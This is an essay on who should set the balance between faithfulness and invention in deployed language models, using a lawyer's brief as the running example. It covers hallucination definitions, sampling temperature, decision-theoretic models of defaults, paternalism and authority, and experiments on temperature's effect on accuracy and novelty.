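# Who should control the balance between faithfulness and invention in deployed AI models

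## What faithfulness and invention mean, and who can set the balance

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and writing assistants, can keep closely to the text and facts it works from, or it can add to them and invent. People want both, often from the same product, and a request does not always show which they want. For example, a lawyer might paste in part of a brief, the written argument that a party files with a court, and type "improve this paragraph of my brief". The paragraph reads: "Our client gave notice on 3 May. The landlord did not reply. Courts have held that such silence may amount to consent." She may want the same three statements in better prose, or she may want a stronger argument, perhaps with a precedent to support the last sentence or a further reason why silence should count as consent. A colleague would know which from the state of the draft, or would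 ask. If she wanted only better prose and the model strengthens the argument, the result contains new material that she has no reason to look for. This has happened to lawyers who asked only for an edit.

Faithfulness means keeping to a given source, text or instruction without adding to it or altering it. Factuality means agreeing with what is true in the world, whatever the source says. Invention means producing content that neither the source nor known fact supports, whether or not anybody wanted it. Hallucination is unwanted invention that the model presents as fact or as coming from the source. For example, a model invents when it writes a villain's childhood at a novelist's request, and it hallucinates when it gives a lawyer a made-up precedent as if it were real.

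### Faithfulness, factuality and novelty

Researchers use "hallucination" more loosely. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to its present, broader meaning of fluent text that is wrong about the world. They imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Researchers who study summarization would call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while those who study general question answering would call it correct.

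Faithfulness and factual accuracy can also conflict in the lawyer's paragraph. Suppose it says the client gave notice on 3 May, but the correct date is 5 May. An edit that keeps "3 May" is faithful but false, like an accurate summary of a mistaken document. If the edit corrects the date without telling the lawyer, it is factual but unfaithful, and she may still object because the date no longer matches her exhibits.

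True additions are harder to classify. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took 500 BBC articles and had annotators check five one-sentence summaries of each, four by machine and one by the journalist. They separated intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents what the document contains, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds something the document lacks. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had been selected as a candidate for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. The journalist's summary and one system's both added "2016", which was correct but not supported by the article. More than 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study were erroneous. Those systems are several generations old, so the rate is no guide to current products, but the question of whether a summary may contain true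 additions is less dated. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on it, and would themselves accept such additions where they improve the summary.

Readers cannot confirm or refute some additions from the source alone. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives an example in which the source is an article about an Ebola vaccine and the added sentence says that China had begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine.

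Liu and colleagues propose to handle all these cases by having someone state three things in advance: what counts as the truth for the task, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Each claim in the output then counts as true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The scheme has a gap where the lawyer most needs help. An argument that her paragraph neither supports nor contradicts counts as unknown, so it isn't a hallucination unless whoever wrote the rules treats the paragraph as complete. But the scheme does show that nobody can call an output a hallucination without first choosing a standard. Liu and colleagues ask application developers to make that choice openly, and concede that it may be subjective where sources conflict.

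The user's request can set part of the standard. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into conflicts with world knowledge and failures of faithfulness, and *HalluScan* (2026) adds a separate category for output that breaks an explicit constraint in the prompt. A user who writes "change only the wording" sets such a constraint, but one who writes only "improve" does not.

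An argument can be novel without being invented. Suppose the model points out that the landlord went on accepting rent on the new terms, which the ledger in the client's file confirms, and builds an argument on that. The argument is new to the brief but rests on real documents. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a workable repair improvised from the tools at hand with a call to a software function that does not exist. Creativity tests that reward distance from the common answer can score the two alike. Invention also need not be novel, since a made-up citation looks like any other citation.

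Much writing on the subject nevertheless treats faithfulness and invention as opposite ends of one scale. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the balance with a single parameter, α, which should be low for medical diagnosis or legal advice and high for fiction or brainstorming. No single setting suits the lawyer's paragraph, because she wants the date and any quotations reproduced exactly and, on the second reading of her request, the most original sound argument available, all within a few sentences.

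Whether creativity and error are nonetheless one thing inside the model is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Tang and colleagues gave 79 models the same 80 tasks and scored every answer for imagination (novelty the prompt allowed) and hallucination (content the prompt did not support). On all 55 tasks where the scores varied enough to compare, models that scored higher on imagination tended to hallucinate less, with a median rank correlation of −0.63. Some of that correlation comes from the design, because an answer earns full credit for imagination only if it passes a check for support. The pattern survived statistical controls for components shared by both scores and for the models' general capability. Of 189 comparisons, 23 passed every test, and 22 of those were negative. But these correlations are across models, so they do not show what happens within one model when somebody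 pushes it towards creativity.

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, studied the components of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They neutralised components one at a time, replacing each one's output with its average, and identified the ten in each model whose removal most harmed story writing. Without some of these components, the models answered more factual questions correctly, and the gain was much larger than from neutralising 200 components at random. So some of the components that help these models write stories also contribute to factual errors. However, one of the two creativity measures was the distance in meaning between consecutive sentences, which gives high scores to large jumps in meaning whether or not they make sense.

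The two findings are compatible. A loose, associative tendency may contribute to both fiction and error in a small model, while the kind of novelty a lawyer could use remains more common in models that make fewer things up. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) adds a reason to doubt that faithfulness and invention are opposite ends of a single scale. It reports that some methods of reducing hallucination increased divergent creativity, the production of many different ideas, while others decreased it, which should not happen if reducing hallucination always meant reducing invention.

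### How a model picks the next word

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes all the text so far, including the deployer's instructions, the lawyer's paragraph and its own unfinished answer, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process, with no step that checks whether the text is true.

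Temperature, written *T*, is a number that sets how random the draw is. It enters in the softmax formula, which Mistral's *Temperature*, a page of the French model maker's documentation, sets out in this form:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here *z_i* is the score of candidate *i*, *p_i* is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates. Suppose the text so far is "The court" and only three words can follow: "granted", "denied" and "dismissed", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "granted" is 7.39/11.11, or 66.5 per cent. At *T* = 0.5 the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them. At *T* = 1.5 the scores shrink to 1.33, 0.67 and 0.

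| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granted | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| denied | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| dismissed | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 14.8% |

Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually takes the top-scoring token every time. Cohere's documentation page *Temperature* says the output will be identical at that setting, but the programming site Real Python says results can still vary.

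Now suppose that the court actually denied the motion. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of the true word from 24.5 to 11.7 per cent, so the model becomes more consistent but is wrong more often. If the court had granted the motion, the same change would have helped. Both documentation pages leave this out of their advice on settings. Mistral links low temperature with accuracy and high temperature with creativity, and Cohere describes high temperature as bringing "less grounding". Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study from the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies. They credit low temperature with repeatability but say that it cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model. Experiments confirm that temperature is a weak control of factual error.

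### The places and the parties

Temperature is one of seven ways to set the balance. The earliest is training, when the model maker (the company that trains the model) decides which answers to reward, and so how readily the model adds material or answers "I don't know". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, models tuned for factuality predict factual answers better and open-ended creative text worse, while models tuned for engaging dialogue or storytelling give more varied answers with more factual errors. Whoever chooses a model therefore also accepts the balance its maker set.

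Grounding means making a model answer from supplied or retrieved documents. It can help a great deal when the answer is in those documents, but it doesn't guarantee that the documents are true or that the model will follow them. Liu and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a model that retrieves a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country with no capital, then names a capital anyway. Freeman and colleagues tested a simple form of grounding in which the software inserted structured equipment data into the request. A judge model preferred the result to the plain version in all 100 runs, but the same model had written the answers, so the score measures its preference and doesn't establish accuracy.

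The deployer, the company or institution that builds a product on the model, writes standing instructions that the model processes before the user's words. For a legal editing tool, these might include "Correct grammar and style; never add a fact, a case or a quotation." The deployer can also add an on-screen setting, such as a switch between "wording only" and "strengthen the argument". Finally, users can set the balance in their own requests. If the lawyer had typed "change only the wording" and the model had complied, much of the difficulty would have gone.

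Five parties can have some control over the balance between faithfulness and invention: the model maker, the deployer, the user, the model itself, and a regulator or profession. The maker, deployer and user can act directly on the seven places, though to very different degrees.

| Place | Model maker | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Controls it | Can retrain further if the maker releases the weights or sells the service | Almost never reaches it |
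| Choice of model | Decides what is on offer | Chooses for the product | Chooses between products, sometimes within one |
| Temperature | Sets the default and can lock it | Can change it where the maker allows | Seldom sees it |
| Grounding | Can build in search | Selects the documents and the rules for using them | Can attach or paste in a source |
| Deployer's instructions | Trains the model to follow them, within limits | Writes them | Usually cannot see or edit them |
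| Setting on the screen | Offers one in its own apps | Decides whether it exists and what it does | Operates it |
| User's own words | Trains how the model responds to them | Can wrap them in a template | Writes them |

One company often fills the first two roles, as when a maker sells its own chatbot. Where the roles are separate, the maker limits what everyone else can control. Freeman and colleagues concentrated on prompts because training requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet do not have. The maker can even remove control over temperature. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation says that the model ignores any custom value, so a deployer who asks for 0.2 gets the default. According to Real Python, Anthropic rejects any value except 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

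The model controls whatever the others leave open. "Improve this paragraph" doesn't specify which reading is meant, and if the instructions and settings don't either, the output depends on inferred intent, which is the model's guess, from the request and its context, at what the user wants. The maker shapes that guess through training, before the lawyer opens her draft. It can train the model to reply with a clarifying question, to edit lightly when in doubt, or to add whatever tends to please. Each of these is a default, which is what the system does when nobody has chosen otherwise.

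A regulator or a profession influences the balance indirectly, through the people and companies that set it. It can require a deployer to offer a setting or display a warning, or it can forbid a use. It can also place no rules on the technology and hold a lawyer responsible for every citation in a document she signs, however it got there.

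## Theory: how costs, knowledge and responsibility bear on who should choose

Whoever sets the balance will sometimes set it wrongly, and the case for giving one party the choice depends on how often that happens and who bears the loss. A small decision model makes both explicit. Suppose a writing assistant receives many requests like "improve this paragraph", which do not show whether the user wants invention, and a share *p* of these users do want it. Inventing for someone who wanted faithfulness causes a loss *L₁*, and staying faithful for someone who wanted invention causes a loss *L₂*. *L₂* is usually smaller, because the user can see that nothing new has appeared and ask again.

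An inventive default loses (1 − *p*)*L₁* per request on average, and a faithful default loses *pL₂*. The faithful default is therefore better when

$$(1-p)L_1 > pL_2$$

If *p* = 0.9, *L₁* = 100 and *L₂* = 1, the inventive default suits nine requests in ten but loses an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 per request. The faithful default is wrong for nine requests in ten but loses an average of only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. These figures, like all the model's inputs, are made up for illustration.

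The assistant could instead infer what the user wants. If it guesses wrongly at the same rate *e* whether she wants faithfulness or invention, the expected loss is *e* × (10 + 0.9) = 10.9*e* per request, which beats the faithful default only if *e* is below about 8 per cent. Or the deployer could offer a switch. Suppose using it takes time and attention worth 0.1 per request. The user will sometimes make a mode error, acting as if the tool were in one setting when it is in another. The switch beats the faithful default only if she does this on fewer than about 7 per cent of requests.

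These limits depend heavily on the inputs. In the table, *L₂* stays at 1 and the switch at 0.1. The last two columns give the error rates below which guessing and switching beat the better of the two defaults.

| *p* | *L₁* | Loss, inventive default | Loss, faithful default | Limit for wrong guesses | Limit for mode errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
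| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 0.9 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

When *p* is 0.9, the inventive default is better only if *L₁* is less than nine times *L₂*. *L₁* is the hardest input to estimate because it depends on whether anyone notices the invention before it does damage.

An overall error rate can mislead, because one kind of wrong guess does much more harm than the other. An assistant that invents for 10 per cent of the users who wanted faithfulness and holds back from 1 per cent of those who wanted invention would misjudge only 1.9 per cent of requests, but it would lose an average of 1.01 per request, more than the faithful default. A cautious assistant with rates of 2 and 30 per cent would misjudge 27 per cent of requests and lose an average of 0.47. A vendor who advertises only that its model reads intent correctly 98 per cent of the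 time therefore leaves out the most important figure, which is how often the model invents for users who wanted faithfulness.

The model so far gives every loss equal weight, whoever bears it. But an invented precedent in a brief can harm the client, the opposing side and the court as well as the lawyer. If 95 of the 100 units of *L₁* fall on other people, the user's own expected loss per request is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 under the inventive default and 0.9 under the faithful one. A user who considers only her own losses will prefer the inventive default, although the total expected loss to everyone is 10. She will prefer the faithful default once her own part of *L₁* exceeds 9 units.

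### The confidence threshold

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a scoring rule for a related problem, whether a model that is unsure of its answer should give it or reply "I don't know". Most popular tests of language models give no credit for that reply, so a model that always guesses scores best. Kalai and colleagues would state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*).

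Let *c* be the chance that the model's answer is correct. Answering is better than admitting ignorance when its expected score is above zero:

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \iff c(1-t)>(1-c)t \iff c>t$$

So the penalty makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above *t*. Suppose a lawyer asks for the year of a judgment and the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. At *t* = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering is worth 0.6 − 3.6 = −3 on average and the model should abstain. (At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3. The 2025 paper prints 2, which contradicts its own formula.) *Answer or Abstain* (2026) expresses the same scores as losses of 1 for abstaining and 1/(1 − *t*) for an error, so at *t* = 0.9 one error loses as many points as ten abstentions.

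The same arithmetic applies when the assistant has to guess whether a user wants invention. Compared with staying faithful, inventing avoids a loss of *L₂* if she wants it and incurs a loss of *L₁* if she doesn't. If *L₁* is 100 and *L₂* is 1, *t*/(1 − *t*) is 100 and *t* is 100/101, so the assistant should invent only when it is about 99 per cent sure that she wants it. If it knows only that 90 per cent of users want invention, it should stay faithful.

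A model can be confident that a statement is true without being confident that the user wants it. It might be 99 per cent sure that a precedent is real, and be right, but still spoil a copy-edit by adding it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* excludes such cases, which it calls "latent context", and gives the example of a user who asks about phones but means land lines. An editing tool would need one confidence threshold for whether a statement is true and another for whether the user wants it.

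Stating a threshold also doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar partial response in Google's Gemma 27B, where a one-point rise in the model's confidence offset only about 0.66 of a point in the instructed threshold.

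Smaller models did worse in Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a confidence threshold of *t* = 0.75, adding an instruction to either answer or say "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point. A user who types "only answer if you are 90 per cent sure" may therefore see more refusals without getting the threshold she asked for. Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, in software that compared *t* with a corrected estimate of the model's confidence. This worked better than the "I abstain" instruction at *t* = 0.5, but it did worse at 0.75 when Moon tuned it on one set of questions and used it on another.

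It hardly matters who chooses the threshold *t* for a test, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random" provided the question states them. A product's threshold needs a better justification. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity, and that users rarely state a threshold in real requests. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), a method for judging estimates of confidence, lets the user set the reward for each outcome, which determines the threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes how to derive a threshold from test questions, a task for the deployer.

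There is a good argument for stating the threshold *t* in the request, whoever picks it. Otherwise a maker has to train for a particular balance between answering and declining, and no single model will suit everyone. A model that responds correctly to a stated *t* may serve every threshold.

### A weight for each task

The parameter α in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, low for legal advice and high for fiction, comes from an equation that gives each task its own weight between accuracy and creativity:

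$$A + \alpha C = \kappa$$

Here *A* measures accuracy, *C* measures creativity and *κ* is the model's total capacity. The paper asserts the equation without fitting it to measurements.

The algebra doesn't quite support the paper's argument. In *A* = *κ* − α*C*, each added unit of creativity lowers accuracy by α units. Ten more points of creativity lower accuracy by two points at α = 0.2 and by twenty at α = 2. A low α for legal advice would therefore mean that creativity reduces accuracy only slightly there, which is hardly a reason for a lawyer's tool to avoid it. Treating α as the value of creativity for the task doesn't help either, because every point on the line then has the same total value, *κ*, and the equation gives no reason to prefer one balance to another.

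A usable version would need one number for the model's trade-off and another for what the task requires. The paper leaves open who picks the second number and who decides which task a request belongs to, since "improve this paragraph of my brief" could count as copy-editing or as advocacy. In the decision model, the ratio of *L₁* to *L₂* serves as a weight. It is 100 to 1 counting everybody's losses and 5 to 1 counting only the user's, and the two ratios support opposite defaults. Setting the weight therefore requires somebody to decide whose losses count, as well as what the task is.

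### The user's purpose and other people's losses

The user has an obvious claim to choose, because she knows what the text is for. The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for leaving such choices to the individual. According to *For Your Own Good* (Lichtenberg, 2016), Mill held that a person cares more about his own well-being than others do and knows far more about his own feelings and circumstances. This seems right in the lawyer's case, since nobody else knows whether she wanted new arguments.

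Lichtenberg grants that people know their own feelings but not that they know their circumstances well enough, because overconfidence and self-deception often mislead them. A lawyer may know exactly what she wants but have no idea how often the model makes up cases. A defender of Mill would answer that the deployer should tell her and then let her choose.

But a deployer has to present the information in some form, and the form affects the choice. Lichtenberg retells a case from the legal scholar William Simon, who early in his career advised a housekeeper accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. Simon went through the advantages of a plea deal, then the disadvantages, and finished by saying that it "wouldn't be total justice", and she was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague raised the same considerations but left the disadvantages of a trial until last, and she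 accepted. The label on a setting can influence users in the same way. "Strengthen the argument" is more inviting than "may add material you did not supply", though both could describe the same setting. This weakens the claim that giving users information leaves the choice entirely to them, but it doesn't justify having the deployer choose instead, since that would influence the result even more.

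Mill's principle rules out interfering with people for their own good, but it allows interference "to prevent harm to others". A novelist who asks for a villain's childhood risks little beyond a bad chapter, whereas a lawyer files her brief with a court that will rely on it. But almost every private choice imposes some loss on somebody else. Lichtenberg gives the example of seat belts, where injuries to people who don't wear them raise everyone's health-care costs. If any outside loss could override the user, she would control almost nothing, so the size of the loss and her own share of it both have to count. In the worked example, the default that is best for her is also best for everyone together as long as she bears more than 9 of the 100 units.

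### Defaults that nobody can avoid

When a user types "improve" without changing any settings, somebody else's choice has shaped the result. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, make this argument with a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director could arrange the food at random, to make the customers best off, to make them as obese as possible, or to match what they would have chosen on their own. Sunstein and Thaler think the last option is harder than it sounds, because customers may have no settled preference before they see the line. They recommend arranging the food for the customers' benefit and leaving them free to take something else.

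In the decision model, the default that matches what people would choose can differ from the one that leaves them best off. A deployer that follows what users want in most requests will set the tool to invent, which suits nine requests in ten, while one that tries to minimise its users' losses will set it to be faithful, if the users bear those losses themselves.

Critics object to the argument that paternalism is unavoidable because defaults are. Zanitelli, in *Default Rules and the Inevitability of Paternalism*, calls this conclusion audacious. A deployer has to pick some default, but its aim doesn't have to be to improve its users' choices. Collins, in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes Hausman and Welch's reply that calculated shaping of choices imposes one agent's will on another, even when the unshaped choice would have been just as flawed. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner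 Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, observes that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. People's preferences can hardly supply that standard if, as Sunstein and Thaler maintain, people often lack clear and stable ones.

A deployer could avoid setting a default by making the user choose every time. Sunstein and Thaler accept that this is possible but point out that people sometimes do not want to choose. In the decision model, a compulsory choice is at least as burdensome as switching away from a default.

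There is a better reply when the default protects someone other than the person choosing, which Sunstein and Thaler call "libertarian benevolence". A deployer that makes a legal tool faithful by default is protecting the lawyer's client and the court, so it need not claim to know the lawyer's good better than she does. However, the default protects them only while she leaves it on, and in the worked example where 95 units fall on others, she has a selfish reason to switch it off. Experiments can measure how often people change defaults.

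### Who knows enough to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal, such as a chief executive, can overrule a subordinate who proposes projects. If she has informed herself, she picks the project that is best for her. Otherwise, she approves an informed subordinate's proposal as long as their aims are not too far apart, because picking blindly would be worse for her. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

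A lawyer who accepts a page of edits without comparing it with her draft is in much the same position. She has the right to reject every change, but the model's guess about what she wanted determines what goes into the brief. Aghion and Tirole show when this is a reasonable way to work. Let *B* be the principal's benefit from her best project, *s* the chance that she informs herself, *a* the chance that the subordinate is informed, and *k* the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the project he likes best. Leaving out the cost of her own inquiries, she expects

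$$sB + (1-s)\,a\,k\,B$$

With *B* = 100, *s* = 0.2, *a* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.8 (again made-up figures), she expects 77.6. If their aims diverge and *k* falls to 0.3, she expects 41.6, still more than the 20 she would get by approving only what she had looked into.

Aghion and Tirole assume that *k* is above zero, but editing can break that assumption, because a fabricated precedent may leave the lawyer worse off than no edit. If *k* averages −0.5, approving unchecked edits lowers her expected result to −16, so she should refuse them. She is most likely to skip the check when she is busy, just as Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal endorses many projects that are not in her interest.

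They also consider when a principal should give a subordinate the formal right to decide. One reason to do so is that the decision matters more to the subordinate than to the principal. By analogy, this favours the user over the model maker, who cannot look into each request and has little at stake in any one paragraph. Their other reason is that a subordinate with the final say will work harder to inform himself. This doesn't apply to a language model, because its tendency to ask or guess comes from training.

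The problem with giving authority to the informed party is that no party has all the information. The user knows the purpose of the text, while the deployer can find out how often each setting goes wrong by running the product on hundreds of examples with known answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* gives a simple procedure, which is to choose a target accuracy (75 per cent in its experiment) and use the lowest confidence threshold above which the answers reach that target on the test examples. A single user could hardly do this.

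Testing can also give false assurance. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) examined thresholds that a deployer might set for each language using about a hundred labelled examples, with the aim of keeping errors to at most 5 per cent of the cases the system handled. On MASSIVE, a multilingual test set, the thresholds missed that target on new examples 47 per cent of the time on average. A large deployer can pay for more examples, which would help, but a test of average error cannot show what a particular lawyer wanted from a particular paragraph. Together these points support having the deployer find out which settings are safe enough to offer and letting the user choose among them.

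### Answering for the harm

The party that answers for a harm has a reason to prevent it, which is the argument for letting that party decide. The decision model supports this argument up to a point. When 95 units of *L₁* fall on other people, the user prefers the inventive default. If a court or a professional body makes her bear 5 more units, for a total of 10, she loses 1 per request under the inventive default and prefers the faithful one. So a rule can change her choice without making her bear the whole harm, although the people who bear the other 90 units would still want compensation when harm occurred.

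Responsibility can also make the decider too cautious. If a deployer answers for all of *L₁* while its users bear *L₂*, it will prefer the faithful default however few of them want it. In an app for writing fiction, where *p* might be 0.999, this would be the wrong choice, because the faithful default loses about 1 per request and the inventive one 0.1. Competition may correct this, because novelists who cannot get invention will leave. With these numbers, the inventive default becomes better for the deployer too once it loses slightly more than a tenth of what its users lose. A deployer whose customers have no alternative may lose less than that.

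A more serious objection is that the person responsible for the harm may not control what causes it. A lawyer cannot usually see the deployer's instructions or change the temperature. She can still read the result before she signs it, and being responsible gives her a reason to do so. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, responsibility raises *s*. But checking works less well for a forty-page brief than for a three-sentence paragraph, and it does not improve the setting itself. If a deployer's hidden instructions tell the model to strengthen every argument, and the lawyer alone is held responsible for the inventions that follow, the deployer has little reason to change the instructions.

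## Experiments on models: what temperature and other settings change

Control over the balance between faithfulness and invention is useful only if the setting has the effect its label describes. We start with temperature because model makers' documentation links low values with accuracy and high values with creativity.

### Temperature and accuracy

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested how 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered questions about supplied documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI. The experiment processed 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them from the documents. A program filled a database with made-up facts and used fixed templates to turn them into documents, so every question had a known answer and no human or model had to judge the replies. Some questions were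 about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, so any specific answer was an invention.

Roig ran each model eight times at each temperature and noted which temperature gave the best score. The experiments covered 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware type.

| Measure | Temperature 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
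| Finding a fact in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Not inventing answers | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Roig concludes that the usual advice to set the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The count does not quite support this, because it compares zero with three other temperatures combined. If temperature made no difference, zero would come first by chance in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, or 22 or 23. Even on the measure of invention, it came first in 42. So zero was a reasonable first guess, although another setting often did better.

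Changing the temperature rarely moved a model's overall accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, though it moved that of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by 8.8 points. The gap between the best and worst models was more than 70 points. On questions about things the documents never mentioned, the best model invented an answer 1.2 per cent of the time and the worst 78 per cent, each at its best temperature. The length of the documents also mattered more than temperature. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7 per cent of these questions when it had 32,000 tokens of documents, and to 70 per cent when it had 200,000.

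Temperature 0 has a reputation for safety, but it can also trap a model in a repeating pattern, because the model always takes the top-scoring token. A little randomness will usually break the loop. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the length limit in 14 per cent of its answers at temperature 0 and 2 per cent at temperature 1. The problem was negligible for most models at 32,000 tokens, so it matters more to a lawyer who uploads a whole case file than to one who pastes in a paragraph.

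Roig tested only open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, only in English and only on questions about documents, but other work suggests the same conclusion. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely answers from supplied text matched reference answers at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Most models' scores changed by at most 0.02, but Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions. *HalluHard* (2026), a test built on long conversations, found the effect of temperature negligible and cites a clinical test in which temperature 0 did not significantly improve results. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), a small model that rewrote personal documents added slightly less unsupported content at higher temperatures, though the results varied too widely to establish a trend.

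### Why another experiment found a steady fall

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They gave five models three sets of general-knowledge questions without any documents, and asked each question ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2, in steps of 0.2. Every model's accuracy fell steadily on all three sets as the temperature rose. The smaller Llama models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy in some cases.

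Before the test, however, Fastowski and colleagues asked each model questions at temperature 0 and kept 1,000 per set that it answered correctly. Every model therefore started with a perfect score that could only fall. They chose this design to measure how reliably a model repeats a fact it can already produce. It doesn't measure which temperature gives the most correct answers overall, because the selection removes every question on which randomness might have helped.

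In the three-word example from the explanation of temperature, the top word had a probability of 66.5 per cent at *T* = 1 and the second word 24.5 per cent. Suppose a model faces 100 such questions, and the top word is correct in 60 of them and the second word in the other 40.

| Temperature | Correct, all 100 questions | Correct, only the 60 that pass the selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
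| 0.5 | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 66.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.3% | 56.3% |

Accuracy falls by 15 points in the first column and 44 in the second. On a harder set, where the top word is correct in only 20 of the 100 questions, the full score would rise from 20 per cent at temperature 0 to about 33 per cent at temperature 1, but accuracy on the selected questions would still fall.

The temperature ranges also differed. Roig stopped at 1, but half of the settings that Fastowski and colleagues tried were higher. High temperatures give unlikely words a much larger share of the probability, so a deployer choosing between 0 and 1 learns little from results at 2.

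*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by putting all 1,094 of its questions to four newer open-weight models at temperatures 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and their ranking stayed the same. The questions were hard, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered only about 16 per cent of them completely at either setting. This fits Freeman and colleagues' point that a low temperature cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

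On the selected questions, Fastowski and colleagues found that answers consisting of a number or a place held up best as the temperature rose, and people's names held up worst. They suggest this is because a name takes more tokens than a year, and each extra token is another chance for random sampling to introduce an error. The same reasoning would apply to the names of court cases, although they did not test any. This is some reason to avoid high temperatures in a legal tool that recalls citations from memory, although a low temperature will not stop it from making cases up.

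### Temperature and novelty

Temperature may do little for invention, as well as for accuracy. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the instruction "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. They compared the stories by computer and had people judge them for novelty, coherence and two other qualities. Stories written at higher temperatures were judged slightly more novel, but the link with lower coherence was stronger. The computer comparison suggested that raising the temperature did not lead the model to new kinds of story. The experiment used a single prompt and a model that is now several generations old, and it allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which excluded the strangest words.

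Newer work finds a clearer effect by measuring something different. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, had models solve practical problems with everyday objects, propose research ideas and write stories. At each step they drew ten possible continuations, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated how widely the model's probability was spread over the groups:

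$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

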